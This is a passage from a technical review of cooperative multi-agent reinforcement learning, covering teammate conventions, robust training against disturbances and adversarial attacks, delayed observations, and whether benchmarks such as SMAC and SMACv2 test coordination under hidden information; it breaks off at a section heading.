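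Preparing each robot separately for this is not enough. In an example from the paper, three robots each pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one picks 1. Company B's robots pick 1 with probability 1/3. If two of them play with one robot from company A, the team wins 4/9 of the time whatever A's robot does, so A's robot has nothing to learn. If A supplies two robots and B supplies one, and A's robots both follow the same random rule, the team still wins at most 4/9 of the time. But if one of A's robots always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, the team wins whenever B's robot picks 0, which is 2/3 of the time. Company A's robots therefore do best when they share a convention and have realistic expectations of how B's robot will play.

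In the paper's method, policy optimisation with agent modelling (POAM), each agent compresses its local history into a short description of its teammates. During training, POAM checks the description by using it to predict what the teammates see and do. The agent's policy takes the description as an extra input, so the agent can adapt to the partners it has met.

Wang and colleagues obtained the outside teammates by training teams with five standard algorithms, including VDN, QMIX and MAPPO. Even separate runs of the same algorithm produced incompatible conventions, so the problem also occurs outside Hanabi. On a pursuit task and four StarCraft battles, POAM either learned faster than the methods it was compared with or ended with a higher reward. It also did better with teams it had not trained with. However, those teams came from the same five algorithms, so the test gives little evidence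 of how POAM would perform with other kinds of partners or with teammates that break down.

### Whether a fixed team is entitled to its conventions

An engineer who trains two robots and will only ever use those two can reasonably ignore cross-play. The value of a joint policy in a Dec-POMDP depends on how well its members perform together, and a good plan often includes an arbitrary choice, such as which of two callers rings back. Giving up such choices can lower the reward considerably. Alice and Bob earn 10 with an agreed signal and 5 without one. In Hanabi, agents that rely only on the literal content of hints score about 3.6 points less than the best self-play agents.

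Noise alone is often a poor reason to abandon a convention. Suppose Bob misreads the light with probability ε but always recognises a pet he can see. The signal is then worth 10(1 − ε) − 10ε = 10 − 20ε, which is more than 5 if ε is below 1/4.

The objection therefore holds for the cross-play results, which are strong evidence that separately trained agents fail together, but not that the original partners will fail outside the simulator. The original partners will fail there only if their convention gives them no way to recover from an error. "Blue means play the first card" is arbitrary, but it depends on a hint that the partner has just seen, so one misunderstanding need not spoil the next hint. The robots' 50-step script does not depend on what happens as they carry it out. They could keep their arbitrary route and still be safe if each move began only when both had felt the crate stop.

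The members of a fixed team may also change. If a robot breaks down and its replacement runs a copy of the old policy, the team keeps its convention. If the engineer instead trains the replacement from scratch in a simulator with a new partner, the replacement and the remaining robot are like agents from different training runs, even though they have the same owner and learned the same task.

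## Fifth explanation: deployment differs from training

According to the fifth explanation, teams fail when their sensors, movements or delays after deployment differ from those in the simulator, because the agents then face situations for which they have never learned a response. Noise that is present in training, as in MessySMAC and the noisy tasks in the TANDEM experiments, is part of the task the agents learn. Training optimizes their rewards under that noise, so their policies account for it as far as local histories permit.

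The three-step tiger game illustrates the difference between the two cases. Suppose the agents keep the best local policies for 85% hearing accuracy, which open a door only after two matching sounds, but a microphone fault lowers the accuracy to 70%. The chance that they open different doors rises from about 3% to 9%, and their average reward falls from 5.2 to −12.7. Agents trained with the faulty microphones could have earned at least −6 by listening at all three steps. So at least 6.7 of the 17.9 points lost come from policies that no longer suit the task, and the rest come from poorer information. A drop in reward alone doesn't show how much of the loss was avoidable, but a developer can estimate this by retraining a team under the new conditions.

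### How one error spreads

Suppose three robots, A, B and C, carry a long crate down an aisle in single file, and each follower sees only the robot directly ahead. In the simulator, A's camera was perfect and A stopped only at the loading bay at the end. B learned to lower the crate when A stopped, and C learned to lower it when B did. After deployment, the following happens:

1. Halfway down the aisle, A's camera mistakes a shadow for a person. A stops, which is reasonable given what it has seen.
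2. B sees A standing still halfway down the aisle. This never happened in training, so nothing has corrected what B's network does after such a history. A stop always used to mean the end of the journey, and B lowers the crate.
3. C has never seen B lower the crate here either, and lowers its own end. Meanwhile the shadow has gone, and A, which can't see behind it, drives on and pulls the crate to the floor.

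If A's camera makes this mistake on 1% of steps, almost 40% of 50-step journeys include at least one mistake, and with the policies above the team drops the crate on those journeys. Followers that waited for A to move again would lose half a step per journey on average. If the simulator had included the same shadows, B would have seen A stop in many places and could have learned to wait.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, observed similar chains of errors in StarCraft. They had an adversary control one of four marines in a team fighting three enemies. In one battle, the adversary left the fight and drew two teammates after it, so the last marine faced all three enemies alone. In another, the adversary advanced, and two half-healthy marines retreated as if the adversary were coming to help. Their retreat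 exposed a weaker marine, which the enemy killed at once. These battles show that errors can spread, but not how often they would spread from an ordinary fault, because the adversary had learned to do as much harm as possible.

Lin and co-authors (2020) found that attacking a single agent can be enough to harm a cooperative team. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) also studied what happens after a disturbance ends. They measured robustness as the reward a team earns during the disturbance, and resilience by starting a new, undisturbed episode from the state the disturbance left behind. Some teams had one property without the other. Teams that were robust but not resilient had often seen too few unusual starting states in training, which is the weakness of robots B and C.

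### The worst case in an allowed set

Developers can prepare a team for conditions outside the simulator by changing the objective. Robust training looks for the joint policy

max_π min_{u ∈ U} J(π, u),

where U is the set of disturbances that the developer allows for, and J(π, u) is the average reward of joint policy π under disturbance u. Ordinary training is the special case in which U contains only the simulator.

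The choice of U can decide which policy wins. In the three-step tiger game, two simple policies have these values:

| Hearing accuracy | Open after two matching sounds | Always listen |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +5.2 | −6 |
| 80% | −0.1 | −6 |
| 75% | −6.1 | −6 |
| 70% | −12.7 | −6 |

If U covers accuracies from 80% to 85%, opening a door has the better worst case, at −0.1. If U extends down to 70%, always listening has the better worst case, but the team gives up 11 points whenever the microphones work properly. The objective also does not weight disturbances by their probability. If one deployment in ten had 70% accuracy and the rest had 85%, opening a door would average +3.4.

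In a team, agents that each prepare for their own worst case may not prepare for the team's. Suppose one robot in a shop can put umbrellas outside and another can put out ice cream. Umbrellas earn 10 in rain and lose 4 in sunshine, and ice cream does the reverse. Each robot, looking only at its own worst case, leaves its goods inside, and the team earns nothing. If both put their goods out, the team earns 6 in either weather.

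*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates every agent's actions in the environment that is worst for the team. It proves that robust versions of VDN and QMIX then satisfy a robust form of IGM, provided that the team value splits correctly in every allowed environment. That condition is hard to meet because the worst environment may differ between joint actions. In the shop, the worst-case values are 6 if both robots put their goods out, −4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum or monotonic mixture can represent these values, although a sum is exact for rain alone and for sunshine alone.

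One of the two sets that Qu and colleagues use allows the environment, at each step, to move to an arbitrary outcome with probability ρ. They assume that the worst outcome is a failure worth 0, so the learning target becomes

r + γ(1 − ρ) × (value of the next step).

An ordinary learner with a smaller discount factor would make the same updates. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, for example, the discount factor falls to 0.891. This kind of robustness therefore means giving later rewards less weight.

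Qu and colleagues tested this set in StarCraft, in the battle of three stalkers against five zealots. After training, they added strong random noise to enemy positions. Robust training with a small ρ significantly raised the win rate for both VDN and QMIX, but a larger ρ made the agents overcautious and lowered it.

They also trained agents to control heating and cooling in a simulated building, then tested them in a different season, with the climate either unchanged or different too. The table gives normalised rewards for ordinary training and for robust training with the other set, which limits how much probability can move between outcomes. QTRAN is a factorisation method that learns a separate joint value alongside the agents' own values.

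| Method | New season, ordinary | New season, robust | New season and climate, ordinary | New season and climate, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.877 | 0.898 | 0.440 | 0.627 |
| QMIX | 0.895 | 0.916 | 0.478 | 0.520 |
| QTRAN | 0.816 | 0.861 | 0.654 | 0.733 |

The gains are larger when deployment conditions differ more from training, but the evidence is uneven. QMIX's gain of 0.042 in the harder test is smaller than the standard error of either average. An earlier robust method that trains on several environments scored 0.624 with VDN in that test, about the same as the new method, although it did much worse with QMIX and QTRAN.

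Theory for robust training still lags behind practice. Gai and Shi (2026) point out that earlier algorithms with proven limits on how much data they need worked only for problems small enough to store in a table. Their paper, *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, extends such guarantees to large state spaces.

### Making policies less sensitive to noise

Developers can also add noise to the observations during training, or penalise policies that react too strongly to it. ERNIE, a method that Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, does the latter. For each observation o, the training software searches for the small change δ that alters the agent's action most:

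R(o) = max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} D( π(o + δ), π(o) ).

Here D measures the difference between the policy's two outputs. The software adds λR(o) to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot always brakes when it measures a gap of less than 1 metre and never otherwise. Near that limit, a measurement error of 2 centimetres can change its probability of braking from 0 to 1. If the probability instead falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the gap widens from 0.9 to 1.1 metres, the same error changes it by at most 0.1. However, the smoother robot sometimes brakes unnecessarily at 1.05 metres, and smoothness won't help if it misclassifies a shadow as a person.

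Bukharin and colleagues prove that if the action probabilities change by at most L per unit of change in the observation, noise of size ε lowers the value by at most

2Lε / (1 − γ)².

This limit is loose, like the one on how much delayed messages can reduce performance. With rewards between −1 and 1, as the proof assumes, and γ = 0.99, it is informative only if Lε is below 0.01. The proof also covers only policies that act on the current state, so it doesn't apply when a false observation stays in an agent's memory and affects its later choices.

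In their main test, Bukharin and colleagues trained four agents to control traffic lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions. They kept conditions fixed during training, then changed the car speeds, traffic flows and road network or added observation noise. The ordinary agents lost reward under small changes, while ERNIE's agents were more stable. A version that used random changes δ instead of the worst ones performed well with random observation noise but poorly with different car speeds. On four tasks with simulated particles, ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG at every noise level.

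He and co-authors also address uncertain observations. Their method, as Bukharin and colleagues describe it, trains an adversary to alter what each agent sees and searches for an equilibrium in which the agents are prepared for those alterations. Li, Guo and colleagues later tested the method and found that it withstood disturbed observations but failed when a teammate's actions changed.

### A faulty teammate as a hidden type

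Li, Guo and colleagues start instead with a teammate that behaves wrongly for any reason, which computer scientists call a Byzantine failure. Every agent begins each episode with a hidden type, 0 for sound or 1 for faulty, and an adversary chooses the faulty agent's actions. This makes the task a Bayesian game, in which players do not know one another's types. Each agent chooses its actions based on its belief about which agent is faulty, bᵢ(θ) = P(θ | hᵢ), where θ lists all the types.

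Suppose 1% of teammates are faulty. At each step, a faulty teammate has a 50% chance of retreating without reason, and a sound one has a 5% chance. The probability that a teammate is faulty rises to 9% after one such retreat, 50% after two in a row, and 91% after three. An agent that abandoned its teammate after the first retreat would usually be wrong, while one that waited for certainty would have to act for several steps without knowing whether to trust it. The paper's proof that these beliefs are never a disadvantage applies only in the long run, once the agents have identified the faulty teammate.

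A network learns to estimate the belief from the local history, because updating it exactly would require knowing the teammates' policies. In the StarCraft battle with four marines, the resulting agents earned close to the maximum reward of 20 even under a worst-case adversary. They did about as well as agents that knew who was faulty, and their normal performance matched MAPPO's. Averaged over several kinds of disturbance, their StarCraft reward was 25% higher than the baselines'. The method assumes that only one agent is faulty and that it is the same agent for the whole episode.

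These agents also withstood noisy observations, although they had not trained with them. Li, Guo and colleagues explain that a false observation can do harm only by changing an agent's actions. Yet Li, Mao and colleagues, whose study has the same first author, cite this method as one whose agents withstand disturbed actions but remain vulnerable to disturbed observations. The explanation covers only part of the problem. Teammates can learn to allow for the strange actions of an agent with a faulty camera, but that agent still has a false history of observations and needs a different remedy.

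### Training against coordinated disturbances

Robust training usually disturbs one agent at a time, so the others can learn to help it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a disturbance that also affects the helpers:

1. A planning network predicts when an attack would do most harm. At such a moment, the attacker picks a random agent and replaces its action with the one that most lowers the team value.
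2. The attacker estimates which teammates would change their behaviour most in response.
3. For the next few steps, it replaces those teammates' actions too.

The attack was devastating for a battle between eight marines on each side. Changing at most ten actions lowered QMIX's win rate from 98% to 11%. Agents trained against the attack with the paper's own method, WALL, still won 84%. The next table gives average win rates over six battles. All methods build on QMIX:

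| Training | No attack | Random actions | Learned attacks on one agent at a time | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| With random actions | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL: against one learned attacker | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP: against several attackers | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
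| ROMANCE: against a diverse set of attackers | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Wolfpack changes several agents' actions at once, so part of the extra damage may come from the larger number of changes. But Lee and colleagues also tried a version that attacked the nearest teammates instead of those most likely to respond, and it did less harm. This supports the idea that the attack works by disrupting the team's response.

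WALL did best against every attack, including two kinds it had not trained on. Agents trained with random actions, the simplest remedy, came second against Wolfpack, ahead of all the methods with learned attackers except WALL, and performed no worse in normal play.

### Observations that arrive late

Delay can make an observation wrong even if every sensor is accurate. Suppose one robot moves from square 4 to square 5 just as another moves from 5 to 6. An observer that receives the first robot's new position and the second robot's old one sees both on square 5. The robots were never on the same square, and an observer trained without delays has never encountered an observation like this.

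*Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the Dec-POMDP by giving each part of an agent's observation its own random delay. An agent may then see itself as it is now, a teammate as it was one step ago and an enemy as it was three steps ago. To correct for these delays, a network called the compensator predicts the current observation from earlier observations, recent actions and the age of each part. One version predicts the whole observation at once. The other moves forward one step at a time, updating only the parts that are still out of date. This takes longer but suits delays that vary.

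The compensator makes poor predictions early in training, which could mislead the agents while they explore. The simulator therefore gives the agents up-to-date observations at first and gradually replaces those observations with predictions. The critic receives the undelayed state throughout, and another stage of training uses distillation.

Fu and colleagues tested this with VDN and QMIX on particle tasks and StarCraft. They report that both fixed and varying delays severely reduced the ordinary methods' performance. With compensation, performance in some settings returned to its level without delays. The compensator requires the age of each piece of information, so a real system would need reliable timestamps. The compensator also can't predict an event that the older information gave no sign of.

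### What protection costs and how far it extends

Protection sometimes lowers normal performance. Always listening in the tiger game is an extreme case, and without any attack, RARL's win rate was 6 percentage points lower than ordinary QMIX's. But Qu and colleagues found that robust training sometimes improved performance even in the training environment, and they suggest that it reduces errors caused by partial observability. WALL and training with random actions did not visibly lower performance either, but ordinary QMIX already won almost every battle on these maps, so these results are little evidence about tasks where a team needs to be very precise.

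Disturbances that the developer didn't foresee are harder to protect against. Qu and colleagues guarantee that the team will do at least as well as its robust value, but only if the deployed environment belongs to the allowed set. Li, Mao and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments to test how far protection extends, using MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents that differ from one another. The 18 tasks involved robotic hands, quadrotor drones, traffic lights and voltage control in power grids. The researchers trained the agents without added disturbances, then applied 13 kinds of disturbance to the observations, actions or environment.

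Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best in normal conditions also tended to be the most robust, but this link weakened as disturbances became more severe. Robustness was also less correlated across kinds of disturbance than within a kind. A team that coped with small disturbances to all its agents might fail when a larger one affected a single agent. The paper calls these kinds of robustness uncorrelated, but its tests show only that the correlations are lower.

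MADDPG handled disturbed actions best, while MAPPO and HAPPO handled disturbed observations best. Li, Mao and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the noise it adds to actions throughout training. A larger entropy bonus, which also improved cross-play in Hanabi, made MAPPO and HAPPO teams more robust and resilient.

Choosing the best settings for each task improved robustness by 35% on average and resilience by 60%, without any special robust method. Better settings also improved ERNIE's robustness by 66%, so when one method is carefully tuned and another is poorly tuned, the difference in their results may be due largely to the tuning. A developer would probably gain less in practice, because the researchers chose the settings by their combined score in normal play, robustness and resilience, and a developer can't use such a score to prepare for a disturbance that nobody has thought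 to simulate.

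## Whether standard benchmarks can show the failure

Much of the evidence for and against the five explanations comes from benchmarks, the shared tasks on which researchers compare algorithms. MAPPO's good results in StarCraft, for example, count against the second explanation only if agents there have to cope with missing information. If the fourth explanation is right, agents can earn a high score by repeating a memorised routine, and such a score is no evidence that they can coordinate under uncertainty.

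### Winning battles by the clock

The original SMAC has 14 battles, each with fixed teams and starting positions. In some, the enemy has extra units, and others require a particular trick, such as retreating while shooting at slower pursuers. When Ellis and colleagues examined the benchmark, algorithms, including some that trained each agent independently, were already winning nearly every game on most maps.

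Ellis and colleagues trained MAPPO and QMIX agents whose policies received only the time step and the agent's own number. Such an agent can learn when its unit should take each action, but it can't react to what happens around it. Training still used the true state, as usual. On at least four maps, MAPPO's clock-only agents did as well as agents with normal observations. With 8 marines against 9, or 27 against 30, agents with normal observations did much better, but clock-only agents still won often.

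Neither algorithm learned a good clock-only policy on four maps:

- 5 marines against 6
- 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6
- 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots
- a corridor that 6 zealots have to hold against 24 zerglings

Only the first two of these are among the six battles in which Phan and colleagues compared AERIAL with QMIX and MAPPO, so the other four battles in the comparison are poor tests of whether a method copes with hidden information.

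However, the clock-only agents received some information besides the time. At every step, SMAC's software gives each agent a list of available actions, which includes an attack only if the target is within range. Suppose that for several steps an agent's network gives "attack enemy 3" a probability of 90% and "move forward" 10%. While enemy 3 is out of range, the software rules out the attack and the agent moves forward. Once the enemy comes within range, the agent attacks nine times in ten. Its behaviour depends on the enemy's distance even though its network received only the time. The results therefore show that agents need very little information to win, but not that they could win with a fixed sequence of moves.

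A second test examined agents trained in the normal way. For each map, Ellis and colleagues recorded about 12,000 battles from each of three trained QMIX teams. They then hid some of the inputs and trained a new network to predict the team values that QMIX had estimated. They measured the error relative to the average value:

error = √( average of (predicted Q − original Q)² ) / average Q.

With every feature of every unit hidden, the new network's error was below 12% on all tested maps except the one with 5 marines against 6. On that map, hiding everything raised the error by only 7 percentage points, from 14% with nothing hidden.

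Accurate predictions of future reward are weaker evidence than the clock-only agents. If a team wins every battle in about the same time, its future reward is easy to predict, even if its units have to react to every enemy move. But an agent chooses by comparing the values of its actions. If attacking is worth 10.0 and retreating 9.8, a prediction with a typical error of 5% can't show which is better.

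### Hidden information that matters to a teammate

A test of coordination under uncertainty needs random events, because otherwise the agents can do without observations. But randomness alone is not enough. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something that affects what another agent should do, and the other agent doesn't know it and can't infer it from its own observation.

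A partner's sound in the tiger game meets this definition because it can change an agent's best action and the agent can only guess what it was. If both agents instead heard a single shared sound, still correct 85% of the time, they would know no more about the tiger than before, but neither would know anything the other didn't. Both could then open the door away from the sound, and the last step of the two-step game would be worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = +9.5 instead of −2.

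In the original SMAC, a unit rarely needs to know what a teammate has seen. The two sides start close together, and units can see further than they can shoot, so a unit can move into range and attack whatever it sees.

### Random teams and starting positions

SMACv2 randomly draws each unit's type from three possibilities at the start of every battle. It also randomizes the units' positions, either with the two sides as mirror images or with the agents in the centre and enemies around them. It replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with each type's real ones, except that it sets a minimum attack range. The random teams and positions are initial-state noise, and MessySMAC adds observation noise as well.

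Clock-only agents did not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map. In the prediction test, hiding all features raised the error by at least 12 percentage points on every map tested, compared with at most 7 on the original maps. The new benchmark therefore requires agents to look at what is around them.

It was also much harder. After 10 million training steps, QMIX and MAPPO won about half their battles against equal teams and very few when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23. Later methods did better. AgentMixer won about two thirds of its battles with five units on each side and about half with ten. But QMIX, a 2018 method, still came first in some of the battles that Matsunaga and colleagues reported in 2026.

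It is less clear whether SMACv2 also requires agents to know what their teammates see. Ellis and colleagues found that MAPPO and independent PPO performed almost identically, so a central critic with the true state added little. In the AgentMixer experiments, Li and colleagues gave MAPPO's agents the full state during execution too. These agents did about as well as agents with local observations, so Li and colleagues conclude that global information is not important on SMACv2.

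If so, neither split information nor the information gap can explain many of the defeats there. But the comparison depends on what MAPPO can learn. The full state is a larger input, and agents that receive it still choose their actions separately. A better algorithm might gain more from the full state.

### The restricted-sight challenge

Ellis and colleagues also designed a version of SMACv2, called the extended partial observability challenge, in which agents need information that only a teammate has. The first agent to see an enemy can always see it when it is within range. For every other agent, the software makes one random draw per enemy. With probability p, the agent can see that enemy normally, and otherwise the enemy stays invisible to it for the rest of the battle. The recommended setting is p = 0, so only one agent can ever see each enemy.

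In this version, the software no longer provides the list of available actions, which would reveal when an invisible enemy was in range. If an agent attempts an impossible attack, the attempt has no effect. Six agents fight five enemies, because when five agents fought five enemies, they struggled so much with basic skills that the visibility setting made less difference.

With p = 1, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving the task in several cases, while with p = 0 they struggled to reach even modest win rates. Raising p to 0.5 helped little. At 0.5, an average of 3.5 of the six agents can see a given enemy, but all six can see it only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Ellis and colleagues suggest that the group therefore still has difficulty agreeing on a target.

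The drop in win rate from p = 1 to p = 0 is better evidence of meaningful partial observability than anything in the main version of SMACv2, because the battle is otherwise the same. But it doesn't show how much of the drop agents could avoid, because nobody knows how often the best local policies would win at p = 0. The drop may come from information being split among the agents, from poor learning, or from both.

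### Four measures of what agents use

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) ran a wider audit of 37 tasks from seven groups. They trained agents with independent PPO and MAPPO, each with and without a recurrent network, and ran each combination with ten random seeds. They then used mutual information to measure what the agents' actions depended on.

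The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X helps to predict Y. The conditional form I(X; Y | Z) measures how much X helps if Z is already known. Let Aᵢ be agent i's action, Oᵢ its latest observation and Pᵢ everything it saw and did before that. The four measures are:

- **Use of history**, I(Pᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ): how much an agent's past helps to predict its action, beyond what its latest observation shows.
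- **Private information flow**, I(Pᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | Pⱼ, Oⱼ): how much one agent's information helps to predict another's action, beyond what that other agent knows.
- **Same-step action coupling**, I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ): how closely two agents' simultaneous actions are related, beyond what their latest observations explain.
- **Influence over time**, the average over all steps of I(Pᵢ; Aⱼ | Pⱼ): how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, beyond that other agent's own past.

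The researchers divide each measure by the uncertainty about the action that remains without the extra information, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

In one of the audited tasks, a speaker that can't move has to tell a listener which goal to reach. Only the speaker knows the correct goal, and it can communicate only through a narrow message channel. Influence over time was above 0.15, the highest of the three tasks in that group, which fits the design because the listener depends on the speaker's messages. Use of history was about 0.10, and recurrent agents earned significantly more than agents without memory.

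The tiger game provides a check on the measures because we can calculate them exactly. Suppose both agents use the best policies for three steps, listening twice and opening a door only after two matching sounds. At the third step, the four measures are:

| Measure | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use of history | 1 | Once the latest sound is known, the first sound decides between opening and listening |
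| Private information flow | 0 | An agent's own two sounds fully determine its action |
| Same-step action coupling | 0.07 | The same tiger produced both agents' sounds |
| Influence over time | 0.09 | One agent's first sound is evidence of what the other will hear next |

The last value is positive even though the agents can't see or affect each other, so the measure can detect a common cause as well as real influence. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measures capture statistical dependence, not causation.

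The zero for private information flow is a more serious problem, because it applies to every team that acts on local histories alone. Agent j's policy πⱼ(aⱼ | hⱼ) depends only on its own history, so once that history is known, another agent's information cannot improve the prediction of j's action. A positive estimate must come from estimation error or from information missing from the approximated history. The researchers estimate the measure from a finite sample and represent the past by a network's hidden state or a short window of recent steps.

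A more useful measure would be how much reward the team would gain by pooling its observations, which is 14.8 points in the two-step tiger game.

### Results of the audit

Tessera and colleagues counted memory as useful if recurrent agents earned significantly more than agents without memory and also used their history. For the other three measures, they shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and counted a property as present if the original estimate was higher than the average after shuffling. One agent under one training method was enough. The table shows the number of tasks that met each criterion:

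| Group of tasks | Tasks | Memory useful | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving particles) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX (StarCraft-style battles), original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (agents control parts of one robot) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
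| Overcooked (cooks share a kitchen) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory was useful in 16 tasks, or 43%. This figure somewhat overstates the weakness of the benchmarks because it includes five tasks from the original Overcooked, where all agents see everything and therefore have little to remember. Without those tasks, the share is 50%. MPE was the only group in which every task met all four criteria.

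Private information flow appeared in one of the five original Overcooked tasks and in nine of the eleven in Overcooked V2, which adds information that only some agents have. Tessera and colleagues take this as confirmation that the measure works. But the measure's exact value should be zero in both versions, so the increase is at most an indirect sign of the new design.

Memory was useful on all 12 SMAX maps, but this does not prove that agents use their histories to work out what is hidden. Memory can also help an agent follow a timetable, because a recurrent network can count the steps, while an agent without memory knows the time only if its observation reveals it. The SMAX result can therefore be consistent with the finding that clock-only agents do well on many SMAC maps. The battles may also differ, since SMAX is a separate implementation.

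Tessera and colleagues also added noise to the observations of agents without memory in two MPE tasks. The agents whose actions depended more on their observations lost more reward. A team may therefore withstand noise only because its actions depend little on its observations.

### Whether the tasks or the algorithms are at fault

The main objection to the audit is that it measures what PPO agents learned rather than what the tasks require. If memory doesn't help, the task may not reward it, or the algorithm may have failed to learn to use it. Tessera and colleagues accept that stronger or weaker algorithms could give different results.

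Some evidence suggests that the problem is with the tasks. The Prediction Game showed that recurrent agents can learn to use their memory when a task requires it. In the same earlier study, Tessera and colleagues found that agents with no observations, not even the time, earned a fair amount of reward on several MaBrax tasks.

But the audit's results show that the algorithms are partly responsible. A recurrent network can always learn to ignore its memory, so a well-trained one should do at least as well as a network without memory. Yet recurrent agents scored lower, by median difference, in 14 of the 21 tasks where memory was not significantly useful. The largest deficit was about 1,028 points on a four-legged MaBrax robot. If recurrent networks are that much harder to train, the difficulty could hide a real benefit from memory.

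The tiger game shows how such a comparison can mislead. Over three steps, an agent that remembers only its latest sound can do no better than listen every time, which scores −6. The best policies with full memory score 5.2, so memory adds about 11 points. But in Phan and colleagues' four-step version, MAPPO's agents opened a door immediately and averaged about −15. An audit that used MAPPO would probably have missed the benefit of memory.

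Two studies by the same researchers found that Hanabi agents scored about the same with and without memory, but they interpreted the result differently. The earlier paper concluded that the game does not adequately test memory-based reasoning about other agents. The 2026 audit attributes the result to independent PPO and MAPPO making poor use of recurrent networks. The second interpretation is safer, because the result shows only that these algorithms gained little from memory. The audit provides better evidence about the task where memory does help, as on the SMAX maps.

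The choice of tasks can change which algorithms look best. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested well-known methods on cooperative tasks without opponents. They report that many methods considered best on SMAC and a football benchmark may do worse than standard ones on these tasks. SMAC rewards skills such as surviving enemy attacks, which matter less when a team only has to work together.

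### Measuring how a team coordinates

Even on a suitable task, two teams can earn the same reward in different ways. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) propose measuring how agents coordinate as well as the reward they earn. In their main test, a simulation called STAT, agents choose tasks scattered over a grid, travel to them and complete them. If several agents choose the same task, the closest one gets it and the others are idle for one step. The researchers count these conflicts and the resulting idle agents. They also record how many different tasks the agents take on at once and how quickly they complete them.

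Pairs of algorithms were compared under nine combinations of grid size, number of tasks and number of agents. In 121 of the 276 comparisons, the average rewards differed by no more than 1%. In 26% of those 121, one algorithm produced at least twice as many conflicts as the other, and in 31% one produced at least twice as much forced idling.

Cardei and colleagues then trained three algorithms with a penalty for every agent that lost a conflict. The conflict rate fell by 22% for one algorithm, 12% for QMIX and 4% for independent Q-learning. The reward, measured without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for all three.

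These conflicts have almost no effect on reward, so they are arguably hardly worth measuring. If miscoordination means a loss, they are very minor cases, since each delays an agent by only one step. The measurements would matter more if the same conflicts did more harm after deployment, for example if two robots that chose the same shelf collided. Cardei and colleagues did not test whether teams with fewer conflicts cope better with such a change. STAT is also fully observable, so hidden information does not cause its conflicts.

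Process measures can also be misleading without the reward. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, those trained with MAPPO almost never blocked each other, mostly because they got little done. They made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while robots trained with independent PPO made 2.7, with about 14 times the rate of blocked moves.

### What a test needs to contain

To expose miscoordination, a test needs enough randomness to make a fixed script fail. Researchers can check this by training agents that see only the clock, as Ellis and colleagues did, but without the list of available actions, because that list reveals what is nearby. At least one agent also needs information that changes what a teammate should do. The best check is to run the same task with and without shared observations, as in the restricted-sight challenge. If sharing makes no difference even with a strong algorithm,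 the task is unlikely to reveal losses from splitting information among agents.

Mismatched actions also need to lower the score enough for researchers to notice. An average can hide rare mismatches, so researchers should record each agent's local history and action as well as the reward. They could then tell whether two agents in the tiger problem opened different doors because they had heard conflicting evidence or because one ignored what it had heard.

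All of this can take place under the training conditions, but the fourth and fifth explanations predict a sudden failure only when those conditions change. The test therefore also needs partners, sensor faults or delays that the agents did not encounter in training. Researchers should introduce these changes one at a time, because a team that ignores its observations may pass the test with faulty sensors but fail the one with new partners.

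Finally, researchers need to know how well agents could do using only their local histories. For the tiger game, a planner can calculate this exactly, but the game is too small to show how agents cope with many teammates or long histories. For larger tasks, a hand-written policy with the same limit can provide a lower bound. Suppose trained agents win 20% of battles in the restricted-sight challenge and a hand-written policy wins 45% under the same restrictions. The 25-point gap can't be due to split information, because the hand-written policy has no more information than the trained agents.

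## Whether robots and language-model agents fail in the same way

Almost all the evidence comes from small games and simulated battles, where agents can play millions of steps and the learning algorithm can read the true state. Physical robots rarely have either advantage. Doshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CHORUS* that multi-agent reinforcement learning needs so much practice that it relies on simulators, which makes it hard to transfer to robots that work from camera images. Their robots learn by imitating people instead. Teams of language-model agents usually differ even more from the agents in those games, because most developers combine models that have never trained together. A failure in robots or language-model agents that resembles one in the tiger game may therefore have a different cause.

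### Robots that copy a human operator

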